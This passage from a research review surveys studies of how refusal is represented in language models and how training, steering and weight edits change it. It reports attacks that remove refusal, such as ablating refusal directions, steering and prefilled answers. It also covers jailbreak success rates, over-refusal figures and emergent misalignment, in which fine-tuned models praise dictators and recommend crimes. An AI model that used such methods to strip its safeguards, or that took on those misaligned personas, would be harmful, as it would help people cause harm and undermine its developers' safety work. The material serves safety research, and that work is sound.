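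Part of that difference may come from the researchers measuring the direction at the end of the prompt. After training with reasoning, Gemma and Qwen start every answer by explaining their judgment, so at that point they are about to write an explanation, not a refusal. The direction measured there might capture the harmfulness of the request more than the decision to refuse. This account fits Llama less well, since it often skipped the reasoning on direct harmful requests but showed the same pattern.

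### Activation patching

A direction does not identify the parts of the network that produce a refusal. For that, Nguyen and colleagues used *activation patching*, which swaps activations between two runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a harmful prompt and on a harmless one, and record the activations.
2. Run the harmful prompt again, but replace the activation at one place with the one from the harmless prompt.
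3. Measure how much closer the output comes to that of the harmless run.

Let L be the model's score for the likeliest refusal word minus its score for the likeliest complying word. The effect of a patch is

effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

Suppose L is 4 on the harmful prompt and −6 on the harmless one. If patching an MLP lowers L from 4 to 1, its effect is (1 − 4)/(−6 − 4) = 0.3, so that MLP was promoting refusal. If the patch raises L to 5, the effect is −0.1, so the MLP was suppressing refusal. An effect of 1 means the patch alone moves L all the way to its value on the harmless prompt. Patching replaces the whole activation, so it does not require guessing a direction first.

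Patching every component separately would take many runs. Nguyen and colleagues first patched whole layers and kept the five with the largest effects. They then used gradients to estimate which attention heads in those layers mattered most, and patched those heads and the MLPs properly. The late layers had the largest effects in every model, but the components differed:

| Model | Plain | Reasoning | ORPO |
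|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs |
| Qwen | MLPs | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLPs, the strongest in layer 32 (+0.48) |

In Llama, an attention head had the most influence on refusal after plain fine-tuning, while MLPs had the most after reasoning training and ORPO. The head reduced refusal after all three kinds of training, but less after reasoning training (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15) than after plain fine-tuning. Qwen and Gemma did not show this shift. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three, and in Gemma, influence was spread about as evenly after ORPO as after plain fine-tuning.

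Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning produces a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. MLPs dominated in each model, but the strongest one promoted refusal in Llama and suppressed it in Gemma and Qwen, so the computation may not be the same across models. They also trained with a single random seed, which makes it hard to tell how much a second run would have differed. The experiment does show that the important components are not fixed, so an edit aimed at the attention heads that matter in one model could easily miss the ones that matter in another.

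### The claimed three-way trade-off

No method achieved all three properties that Nguyen and colleagues wanted, a result they call a trilemma. The properties were refusal spread over many components, capability that survives steering toward safety, and safety behavior that small local edits can correct.

Their steering results are the main evidence for the last two properties. The figures below are for steering toward refusal at the strongest setting, in the layers where the refusal direction was largest in relative terms. Accuracy was measured on 200 MMLU questions.

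| Model and training | Jailbreak success, before → after steering | Accuracy, before → after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, plain | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen, plain | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |

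In Llama, half this strength cut accuracy from 28.5%–35.5% to 0%–4%. Guessing would give about 25%, so Llama had little measurable ability to lose. After all three kinds of training, steering preserved capability in Gemma and reduced it in Llama, so whether capability survives seems to depend more on the base model than on the training method. It also depended on the layer. Steering Qwen's plain version in the layers with the largest patching effects lowered jailbreak success less, from 31.2% to 20.4%, but did not reduce accuracy.

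The Gemma model trained with ORPO is nearly a counterexample. Its refusal was spread evenly, its accuracy held up, and steering it away from refusal cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% while jailbreak success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Nguyen and colleagues count the model's high over-refusal against the second property, although they define that property by steering's effect on capability. But steering a single attention head did not correct the over-refusal, so the model fails the third property if "local" means one component.

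None of the nine trained models had all three properties, but this doesn't establish a trilemma, because the experiment doesn't show that the properties conflict. Two of them plausibly do, because if refusal survives the loss of any one component, editing one component probably won't change it much. It is less clear why either would conflict with preserving capability.

### Training refusal to be redundant

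If training determines how concentrated refusal is, developers could try to spread it out on purpose. *Latent adversarial training* seems a natural way to do this. During training, it adds the small disturbance δ to the model's internal activations that does the most damage, and adjusts the weights θ to behave well anyway:

minimize over θ the maximum over δ of Loss(θ, h + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected latent adversarial training to disperse refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but it made refusal more concentrated. They applied singular value decomposition to the differences between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The first two components accounted for about 74% of the variation after this training, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in a model trained with disturbances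 to its input embeddings.

They then removed refusal directions computed from different models and measured how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused:

| Model | Original model's direction removed | Latent-trained model's direction removed | Own direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding disturbances | 24.0% | 13.7% | 38.1% |
| Latent disturbances | 25.8% | 16.9% | 16.9% |

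The latent-trained model's refusal direction suppressed refusal best in all three models. Latent training therefore seems to have made the direction that controls refusal easier to locate, at least in this one model. Abbas and colleagues emphasize that the latent-trained model was the most vulnerable to removal of its own direction, but this result is less clear. Its refusal rate was lower than the original model's by a margin within the uncertainty, and when the same direction was removed from both models, it refused more often than the original.

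*Fail-closed alignment* aims at redundancy directly. The name comes from engineering, where a system fails closed if a fault makes it deny access instead of granting it. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeat three steps up to ten times:

1. Use gradient descent to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Add it to a list, and remove every direction on the list from the activations in all layers whenever the model trains on a harmful prompt.
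3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its output on harmless prompts close to the original's.

If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the listed directions, step 2 replaces h with h − QQᵀh. The model can then lower its loss only by learning to refuse without using those directions. All of this happens during training, so the result is an ordinary set of weights.

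Coalson and Hong trained five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on six kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate fell from 10.9% to 0.5% on Llama3-8B and from 47.5% to 4.6% on Gemma2-9B. Across all five models, the average was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for a version of latent adversarial training. This difference was not quite statistically significant.

Several of the directions still worked in the final models. When added individually to harmless requests, five directions in Llama3-8B, six in Gemma2-2B and four in Gemma2-9B pushed compliance below 80%, and two or three per model pushed it below 10%. This alone is weak evidence of redundancy, since many directions can feed one decision, as with the cones of refusal directions. Removing the directions together is a stronger test, and with all ten removed, Llama3-8B still answered only 1% of harmful requests.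 When Coalson and Hong instead removed only the newest direction in each round of training, the resulting model answered 97% once all ten were removed.

But the test behind the 1% figure partly repeats the training, because the method trains the model to refuse with those directions removed. Searching the finished model for new directions is more informative. Coalson and Hong computed two for each model, one by difference in means and one by gradient descent, and removed them separately. Each cell gives the attack success rate with the difference-in-means direction removed, followed by the rate with the gradient-descent direction removed.

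| Model | Original | Latent adversarial training | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 66.5% / 63.5% | 7.0% / 3.0% | 1.5% / 0.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 92.0% / 93.0% | 51.5% / 23.5% | 0.0% / 17.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 91.0% / 93.0% | 56.5% / 37.0% | 0.0% / 1.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 60.0% / 44.0% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Refusal mostly survived in the fail-closed models, though a new direction still had some effect in Llama3-8B. Latent adversarial training did far better on Llama 2 in Coalson and Hong's experiment than in the one by Abbas and colleagues. This is probably because Coalson and Hong used a version with disturbances designed to elicit harmful answers, while Abbas and colleagues used disturbances that simply raise the loss. The two experiments also scored answers differently.

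Redundancy across directions does not protect against every attack. When the model's answer already began with a few agreeing words, the fail-closed Llama3-8B continued with harmful content 84% to 88% of the time, although three of the other models did so at most 5.5% of the time. Refusal in the fail-closed models must also depend partly on something nobody has identified. In Llama3-8B, the last five of the ten directions were barely active on any prompt, and Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds of training taught the model nonlinear ways to refuse.

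### Consequences for edits and steering

The direction found in an activation experiment is therefore specific to one trained model, and further training may move it, weaken it or add other directions beside it. An operator who steers has to recompute the direction after each round of training. A safety vector is also specific to its training, because it is the difference that one recipe made to the weights. It may work poorly on a model that learned to refuse through another recipe, even if both recipes started from the same base model. The partial transfer between Tulu and Instruct suggests that a vector can still partly work across recipes.

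Redundant refusal is harder to remove, but it might also make wrongful refusals harder to reduce afterwards, because changing any single direction might have little effect. On XSTest, the fail-closed Gemma2-9B answered 76% of the safe prompts, down from 100%. Coalson and Hong did not test whether steering or a weight edit could still correct wrongful refusals in their models.

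## What each intervention costs in capability and wrongful refusals

Weight edits and steering vectors both have a strength setting, such as γ for a safety vector or α for a steering vector. Increasing it usually produces more of the wanted behavior but also more capability loss or wrongful refusals. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that practitioners tune steering strength ad hoc. A result at a single strength therefore depends on that choice as well as on the method.

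Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and solves 80 of 100 mathematics problems, and a developer tries two invented methods on it at three strengths:

| Strength | A: requests refused | A: problems solved | B: requests refused | B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 79 | 75 | 79 |
| 1 | 75 | 78 | 90 | 72 |
| 2 | 90 | 64 | 98 | 50 |

Method B reduces capability less than method A when both produce the same number of refusals. Reaching 90 refusals reduces the number of problems the model solves by 8 with B and by 16 with A, and B is also slightly ahead at 75 refusals. At strength 1, the model solves fewer problems with B (72) than with A (78) only because each unit of strength has a larger effect in B.

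A fair comparison uses whole curves, which show the size of a side effect, such as lost capability, at every level of the wanted effect. One version of a model *dominates* another if it has more of the wanted effect and less of the side effect. If two curves cross, the choice depends on how much effect the developer needs. Wrongful refusals need a separate curve, since a model can keep solving mathematics problems while refusing more and more harmless requests.

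The studies below compare steering with weight changes that were trained directly or calculated from a steering vector, but none tests a subtracted safety vector. A safety vector's side effects could be quite different, because it comes from a separate training run and is applied to a model that has since been fine-tuned, while a trained change is fitted to the model it will run in. The closest evidence is from Hazra and colleagues, whose weight edit caused nearly all of a small loss on MMLU, but they report single points rather than curves.

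### Preference and utility on one scale

Xu and colleagues put three interventions on a common scale by multiplying each by a strength m. The interventions were a trained change to one MLP's output matrix, a LoRA adapter on the same matrix, and a vector added to the residual stream. They tested these on one layer of Gemma-2-9B and one of Qwen-2.5-7B, using questions about psychopathic traits, prompts about seeking power, and ten other concepts.

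Each prompt has two prepared answers, A₊, which shows the target concept, and A₋, which shows its opposite. For a restaurant review, these might be a favorable and an unfavorable one. Xu and colleagues assume that the probability of each answer is a product of two parts:

P(A₊) = P(u)·P(+)

P(A₋) = P(u)·P(−)

Here P(u) is the probability of completing the task properly, whichever way the answer leans, and P(+) and P(−) add up to 1. The two measures follow from this:

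preference log-odds = ln[P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility log-odds = ln[(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

Suppose steering changes the two probabilities as follows (real ones would be far smaller, because they are for whole answers):

| | P(A₊) | P(A₋) | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.060 | 0.020 | 1.10 | −2.44 |
| After | 0.045 | 0.005 | 2.20 | −2.94 |

Steering has made both answers less likely, but it has reduced the probability of the unfavorable one by a larger factor. Preference has risen from 3:1 to 9:1, while utility has fallen. Someone who looked only at how often the model wrote the favorable review would think that steering had failed.

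This narrow measure of utility counts only the two prepared answers, so a model that wrote a third, equally good review would seem to lose utility. It also doesn't test whether the model can still do mathematics or answer harmless requests.

### Why more strength eventually stops helping

All three interventions produced similarly shaped curves. As m increased, preference log-odds rose roughly linearly, then bent and leveled off. Utility log-odds peaked near m = 0, then fell and leveled off as the intervention grew in either direction. In some cases, a very small intervention raised utility slightly.

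Xu and colleagues explain this with the idea that a model's activations normally stay in or near a limited region, and that the later layers learned to process only activations from there. A small push along a direction changes the preference and leaves the activation near the region. A large push takes it outside, where the later layers process it unreliably. They express reliability as a number D between 0 and 1, which for positive m is

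D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

The constant m₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the usual region, L sets how far it can move before reliability drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The two log-odds are then

preference = (αm + β)·D(m) + b

utility = β′·D(m) + b′

where α measures how well the push lines up with the preference direction. Strength increases preference directly through αm, but affects utility only through D. With α = 1, L = 4, p = ½, β′ = 3 and the other constants zero, the formulas give:

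| Strength m | Reliability D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.94 | 0.73 |

The first unit of strength raises preference by 0.89 and lowers utility by 0.32. Increasing strength from 4 to 8 raises preference by only 0.15 and lowers utility by 0.61. With a larger p, preference would eventually fall back toward its starting value.

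The curves fit the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 is a perfect fit). But the preference curve has nine adjustable constants, so the close fit is weaker support than it sounds. Xu and colleagues also did not measure how far activations had moved from their usual region.

A harder test is to fit the curves on training examples and use them to predict new ones. For preference, the average R² was between 0.53 and 0.88 for vectors, between 0.45 and 0.85 for LoRA, and between −3.79 and 0.27 for direct weight changes. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Most of the failures came from a dataset with only eight test examples per concept, so they may be partly noise. Another plausible reason is that a weight change, unlike a fixed vector, has an effect that depends on the input, so its effect on one set of prompts is a poorer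 guide to its effect on another.

### The earlier benchmark

Those ten concepts came from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the first large comparison of steering with prompting and fine-tuning. It has 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the task is to work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

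score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any rating scores 0. A method that inserts the concept but ruins the answer therefore gets a low score.

For each steering method and concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength setting. The averages for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, were:

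| Method | What it changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | The input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, by training | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | Weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, by training | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.165 |

LoReFT trains a low-rank change to the activations and leaves the weights alone, but Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning when they conclude that steering is still far behind prompting and fine-tuning. If the methods are grouped by what they change, the best activation method, LoReFT, beat both methods that change weights. LoReFT also nearly matched prompting on the smaller model, but on the larger one prompting scored about 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77.

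Sparse autoencoders may have scored low more because of how the researchers picked features than because of the features themselves. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervised data to help choose and label features, and came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark.

Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that the way someone finds a change matters more than where it goes. They trained all three forms of intervention with the same objectives, including one of their own called SPLIT. SPLIT trains on both prepared answers, which keeps both likely, and adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer isn't ahead by a set margin. On the ten concepts, the overall scores were:

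| Intervention | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Weight change, ordinary training | 1.45 | 1.13 |
| LoRA, ordinary training | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Vector, ordinary training | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| Weight change, SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| LoRA, SPLIT | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Vector, SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.65 |

A trained vector did about as well as a trained weight change on Gemma and better on Qwen. An untrained vector did much worse on both models. The test set had only 80 examples, so the smaller differences mean little.

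### A wider count of side effects

AxBench counts only two kinds of damage, irrelevance and poor fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, introduced SteerScope, which compares 23 methods on 15 measures, using the same two Gemma 2 models. One measure is how strongly the answers express the concept. Eleven are side effects:

- relevance and fluency
- general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and precise instruction following
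- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- attack success rate and wrongful refusals.

The last three measures cover other languages and dependence on training data.

For each side effect, Yang and colleagues compute the loss d relative to the unmodified model, as a fraction of the measure's range, and then take the average:

composite = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

If fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its 0-to-2 scale and wrongful refusals rise from 5% to 15%, the losses are 0.2 and 0.1. With everything else unchanged, the composite is 0.3/11, or about 0.03.

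They plotted this composite against concept expression, varying the strength of every method with adjustable strength. No activation method exceeded the prompting baseline's concept expression without also having a larger composite. A-PSR, which adds a learned vector in every layer and adjusts its strength to each activation, probably came closest. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12, meaning that the eleven measures lost an average of 11% and 12% of their range.

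The finding doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the measures, and in over 99.8% of them no other method dominated prompting. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, that share dropped to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

"Not dominated" is a modest claim, though, because prompting has one fixed strength and is therefore a single point on the plot. A developer who needs a stronger effect than the prompt produces can still get it by steering, if they accept the damage. Prompts are also a weak safeguard against an adversary, since jailbreaks can get around them.

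The composite is a poor guide to wrongful refusals in particular. If a method raised them from 5% to 60% and changed nothing else, its composite would be only 0.05. If a method made the model refuse 30% more of both harmful and harmless requests, the two changes would cancel out. The ranking of methods also depended on the measure. On the larger model, most rankings agreed fairly well, but the ranking by wrongful refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. A developer therefore can't infer from good mathematics scores that a method keeps wrongful refusals low.

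### How LoRA and full fine-tuning compared

SteerScope includes LoRA and full fine-tuning as baselines. The table compares them with prompting and three activation methods on English prompts. "Gain" is the rise in concept expression, "loss" is the fall in relevance, and "overall" is the rise in AxBench's harmonic mean.

| Method | 2B: gain | 2B: loss | 2B: overall | 9B: gain | 9B: loss | 9B: overall |
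|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

A-PSR scored higher overall than prompting on both models and lost that advantage only when the wider set of side effects was counted. Changing the weights did not work better than trained steering. On the larger model, A-PSR and LoRA lost nearly the same amount of relevance and of fluency, but A-PSR gained 1.41 in concept expression and LoRA gained 0.82. Full fine-tuning lost the most relevance of the six methods on both models.

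The fine-tuning results are the weakest part of the benchmark, however. Yang and colleagues ran LoRA and full fine-tuning at only one strength each, although one can scale a trained weight change just like a vector, as Xu and colleagues did. Testing LoRA at a range of strengths might give much better results. The full fine-tuning figures also cover only 13 concepts on the smaller model and 15 on the larger, compared with 50 for the other methods.

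Which method gains more also depends on the amount of training data. With 24 examples per concept, LoRA's overall gain on the larger model was 0.09, below the 0.21 for difference in means. With 144 examples, as in the table above, LoRA's gain was twice that of difference in means. A developer with very few examples might prefer a difference-in-means vector, despite its poor trade-off.

Tests in English can underestimate how much an intervention degrades a model's responses in other languages. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the smaller model still expressed the concept about as strongly under most methods, but 11 of the 13 methods that worked reasonably well in English reduced relevance more. The loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61 for difference in means and from 0.30 to 0.47 for LoRA.

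All of these tests measure how well a method inserts a topic, and the costs of controlling refusal may differ.

### Turning a steering vector into a sparse weight edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured refusal in *Steer2Edit*. They suspected that steering has side effects because it shifts the whole layer's output, although only a few parts of the layer are involved in refusal. They therefore used the steering vector to find those parts and edited only their weights.

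The vector v for each attention or MLP layer is a difference in means, between refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to ordinary ones. The components they can edit are the output matrix of each attention head and the output weights of each MLP neuron. For a component with weights W, the edit has rank one:

ΔW = λukᵀ

Three steps determine the output direction u, the input direction k and the size λ:

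1. **The output direction.** Set u to v shortened to length 1. Sun and colleagues prove that this is the only choice that leaves the output unchanged in every direction perpendicular to v.
2. **The input direction.** Set k to Wᵀv shortened to length 1. The edit then acts most strongly on the inputs for which the component already writes most along v.
3. **The size.** Compute g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output. Then set λ to zero if |g| is below a threshold, and otherwise let it grow with the distance from the threshold.

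The formula for the third step is

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ limits the total amount of editing and α, between 0 and 1, sets how sparse the edits are. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.4 and the divisor is 0.1. A head with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = 0.3 gets no edit, and one with g = −0.6 gets λ = −2, which weakens a head that was working against refusal. None of this needs gradient training.

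The first two steps scale a component's output along u. Take the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let u be (1, 0). Then Wᵀu is (2, 1), which has length 2.24, and with λ = 1.12 the edited matrix has rows (3, 1.5) and (0, 3), which amplifies the output along u by half. In general, ΔW is a multiple of uuᵀW, so Steer2Edit builds steering by scaling into the weights, with a separate strength for each component and a strength of zero for most of them. Code that scaled the output of the same heads and neurons at run time would have the same effect. If Steer2Edit works better than ordinary steering, the reason must be its choice of components and strengths, not the weight editing.

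### Safety gained and capability lost

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using harmful requests with two kinds of adversarial suffix. They measured utility as average accuracy on school mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. They report that at matched utility, the edited models were 17.2% safer than models using the strongest of three steering baselines. On Mistral, however, contrastive activation addition performed nearly as well as the edit.

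Two other baselines, inference-time intervention (ITI) and AUSteer, also act on selected parts of the network. AUSteer scales chosen activation units. For each method, the table shows the safest setting on Llama 2 and a more balanced one.

| Version | Jailbreaks refused | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| ITI, safest | 81.8% | 9.0% |
| ITI, balanced | 70.5% | 27.2% |
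| AUSteer, safest | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| AUSteer, balanced | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

The edit matched or beat three of the four steered versions on both jailbreak refusals and accuracy. The exception was the balanced AUSteer setting, which refused 11 points fewer jailbreaks but kept 2 points more accuracy. The edit lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, about a fifth of the model's original accuracy. Each method chose its own components, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing, as Sun and colleagues say. Steer2Edit also has three settings to tune, and the first round of the search alone covered 125 combinations.

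Wrongful refusals give the edit a clearer advantage. Sun and colleagues used about 1,000 harmless prompts that cautious models often refuse:

| Version of Llama 2 | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Steered, strength 0.5 | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Steered, strength 1.0 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| Steered, strength 1.5 | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.1% | 66.4% |

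The edited model refused 88% of jailbreaks and the steered model 60%, while both wrongly refused about 66% of harmless prompts. The unmodified Llama 2 already refused most of these harmless prompts, so a less cautious model would better show how many wrongful refusals each method adds.

The results for Llama-2-70B-Chat are harder to read:

| Version | Jailbreaks refused | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
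|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| Steered, strength 0.5 | 74.3% | 50.4% |
| Steered, strength 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| Steered, strength 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| Steered, strength 2.0 | 57.7% | 23.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 97.0% | 35.7% |

Steering at strength 2 led to fewer jailbreak refusals than no steering, which would be expected if very strong pushes take activations out of their usual region. The edited model refused far more jailbreaks than the model steered at strength 1.5, with a similar loss of accuracy, but that loss was 16 points overall and 21 in school mathematics. A developer who could accept a loss of only 4 points would choose steering at strength 1 from this table, because the table includes no weaker edit. The comparison is clearer for the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also takes images. The edited and steered versions both had an accuracy of 76.0%,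 less than a point below the original, and the edited model refused 98.2% of jailbreaks while the steered one refused 85.4%.

### A few late attention heads

In the safety experiments, nearly all the editing went to a small number of attention heads, mostly in later layers, and almost none to MLP neurons. This is partly because the method sets every small λ to zero, but a test of behavior also favored the heads. Editing only attention heads came close to the best combined result, while editing only MLP neurons improved refusal less and reduced accuracy sooner. When the goal was to shorten a model's written reasoning, the useful edits were instead spread over many MLP neurons.

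Nguyen and colleagues often found the strongest influences on refusal in MLPs rather than attention heads, so the heads that Steer2Edit finds in one model probably don't show where refusal is in models generally.

The edits had to be sparse. When Sun and colleagues removed the part of the formula that sets small edits to zero, the edited Mistral model's refusal rate and accuracy were both zero. When they replaced k with the average input, which made the edit less selective, Llama 2 refused about as many jailbreaks, but its accuracy fell from 28.0% to 21.8%.

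In an appendix, Sun and colleagues compare the edit with ordinary training on the refusals used to compute v. Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more jailbreaks, but it often made them refuse ordinary questions too, and accuracy dropped sharply, especially on Mistral. A rank-one LoRA adapter barely changed anything. They attribute these results partly to the small amount of data, but the choice of data matters too. They fine-tuned only on refusals, whereas the steering vector came from both refusals and helpful answers. Developers normally mix in many ordinary questions with helpful answers, as Lu and colleagues did, and training on refusals alone does little to teach a model to keep answering. The edit makes better use of a few examples than fine-tuning on refusals alone, but fine-tuning with a normal mixture of data might have done much less damage to accuracy and caused far fewer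 wrongful refusals.

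## Whether an intervention weakens other safety behavior

Steering or editing a model can make it less safe even if its mathematics scores hold and it refuses no more harmless requests than before, so checking only those two measures can miss the harm. For example, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered Qwen2.5-7B toward shorter answers, which has no obvious connection to safety. The model's attack success rate, averaged over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, rose from 24.5% to 32.5%. SteerScope measures attack success, truthfulness and bias as side effects, but it averages them with all the other side effects.

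### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o's weights on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators and recommending crimes. This spread of bad behavior from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called *emergent misalignment*. Most of it disappeared when the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the answers mattered more than the code itself.

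*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. In Nadaf's version, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

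*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not in models trained on correct advice. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where training uses only a score for the model's own answers. The model trained on insecure code recovered after training on just 200 harmless examples.

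Low rates of misaligned answers are hard to interpret without a control. *Position* (2026) reports that training on harmless data about aesthetic preferences led to misaligned answers 5.9% of the time on eight of Betley and colleagues' questions. In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, insecure code produced rates of 1.8% to 5.2% and the security-course version produced 4.5% to 8.0%, whereas insecure code had the higher rate in the original results.

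All of this is ordinary training rather than weight editing, but adding the full task vector from that training to the original model's weights reproduces the misaligned model exactly.

### The same effect from a steering vector

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether the change in activations from fine-tuning is enough by itself to produce harmful answers. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, ran each model before and after fine-tuning on the same coding requests, and averaged the differences in activations. They then added a multiple of this average to the original model's activations, without changing its weights, and gave it 313 harmful requests on subjects such as disinformation and illegal goods. The table shows how often the answers were both harmful and coherent.

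| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

A vector made the same way from secure code produced no harmful answers in Qwen3.5-27B. That suggests the insecure examples caused the harmful answers, but Cao and colleagues did not scale the two vectors to the same length, so the difference in length could explain part of the result.

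They conclude that steering causes worse misalignment than fine-tuning does, but the comparison mostly reflects the steering strength they chose, which was several times the shift that fine-tuning had produced. In a separate test on the 27B model, adding the shift at its measured size produced harmful answers only 0.3% of the time. Larger multiples raised this to as much as 37%, and still larger ones produced gibberish. On Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning had not increased harmful answers on this test, so the vector cannot have been reproducing damage from fine-tuning.

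The test also differs, because Cao and colleagues measured compliance with direct requests, whereas Betley and colleagues originally asked open questions. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct requests for help with a crime, so Cao and colleagues' result is closer to a loss of refusal across many subjects than to a general change of character.

### What the two spaces share

A single average shift in activations, computed on coding requests, affects answers on unrelated subjects. This is more informative than finding that misalignment caused by fine-tuning appears in the activations, which is expected because weights can affect an answer only through activations. Steering with the shift reproduces only part of the coding habit. In Qwen3.5-27B, the harmful answers scored 40 for needless programming content after fine-tuning and 11 under steering, on a scale of 0 to 100.

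*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that safe behavior on many subjects depends on the same few activation directions, so suppressing them on one subject weakens them on all. Wang and colleagues found a candidate for such a shared direction in GPT-4o, a sparse autoencoder feature they call the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

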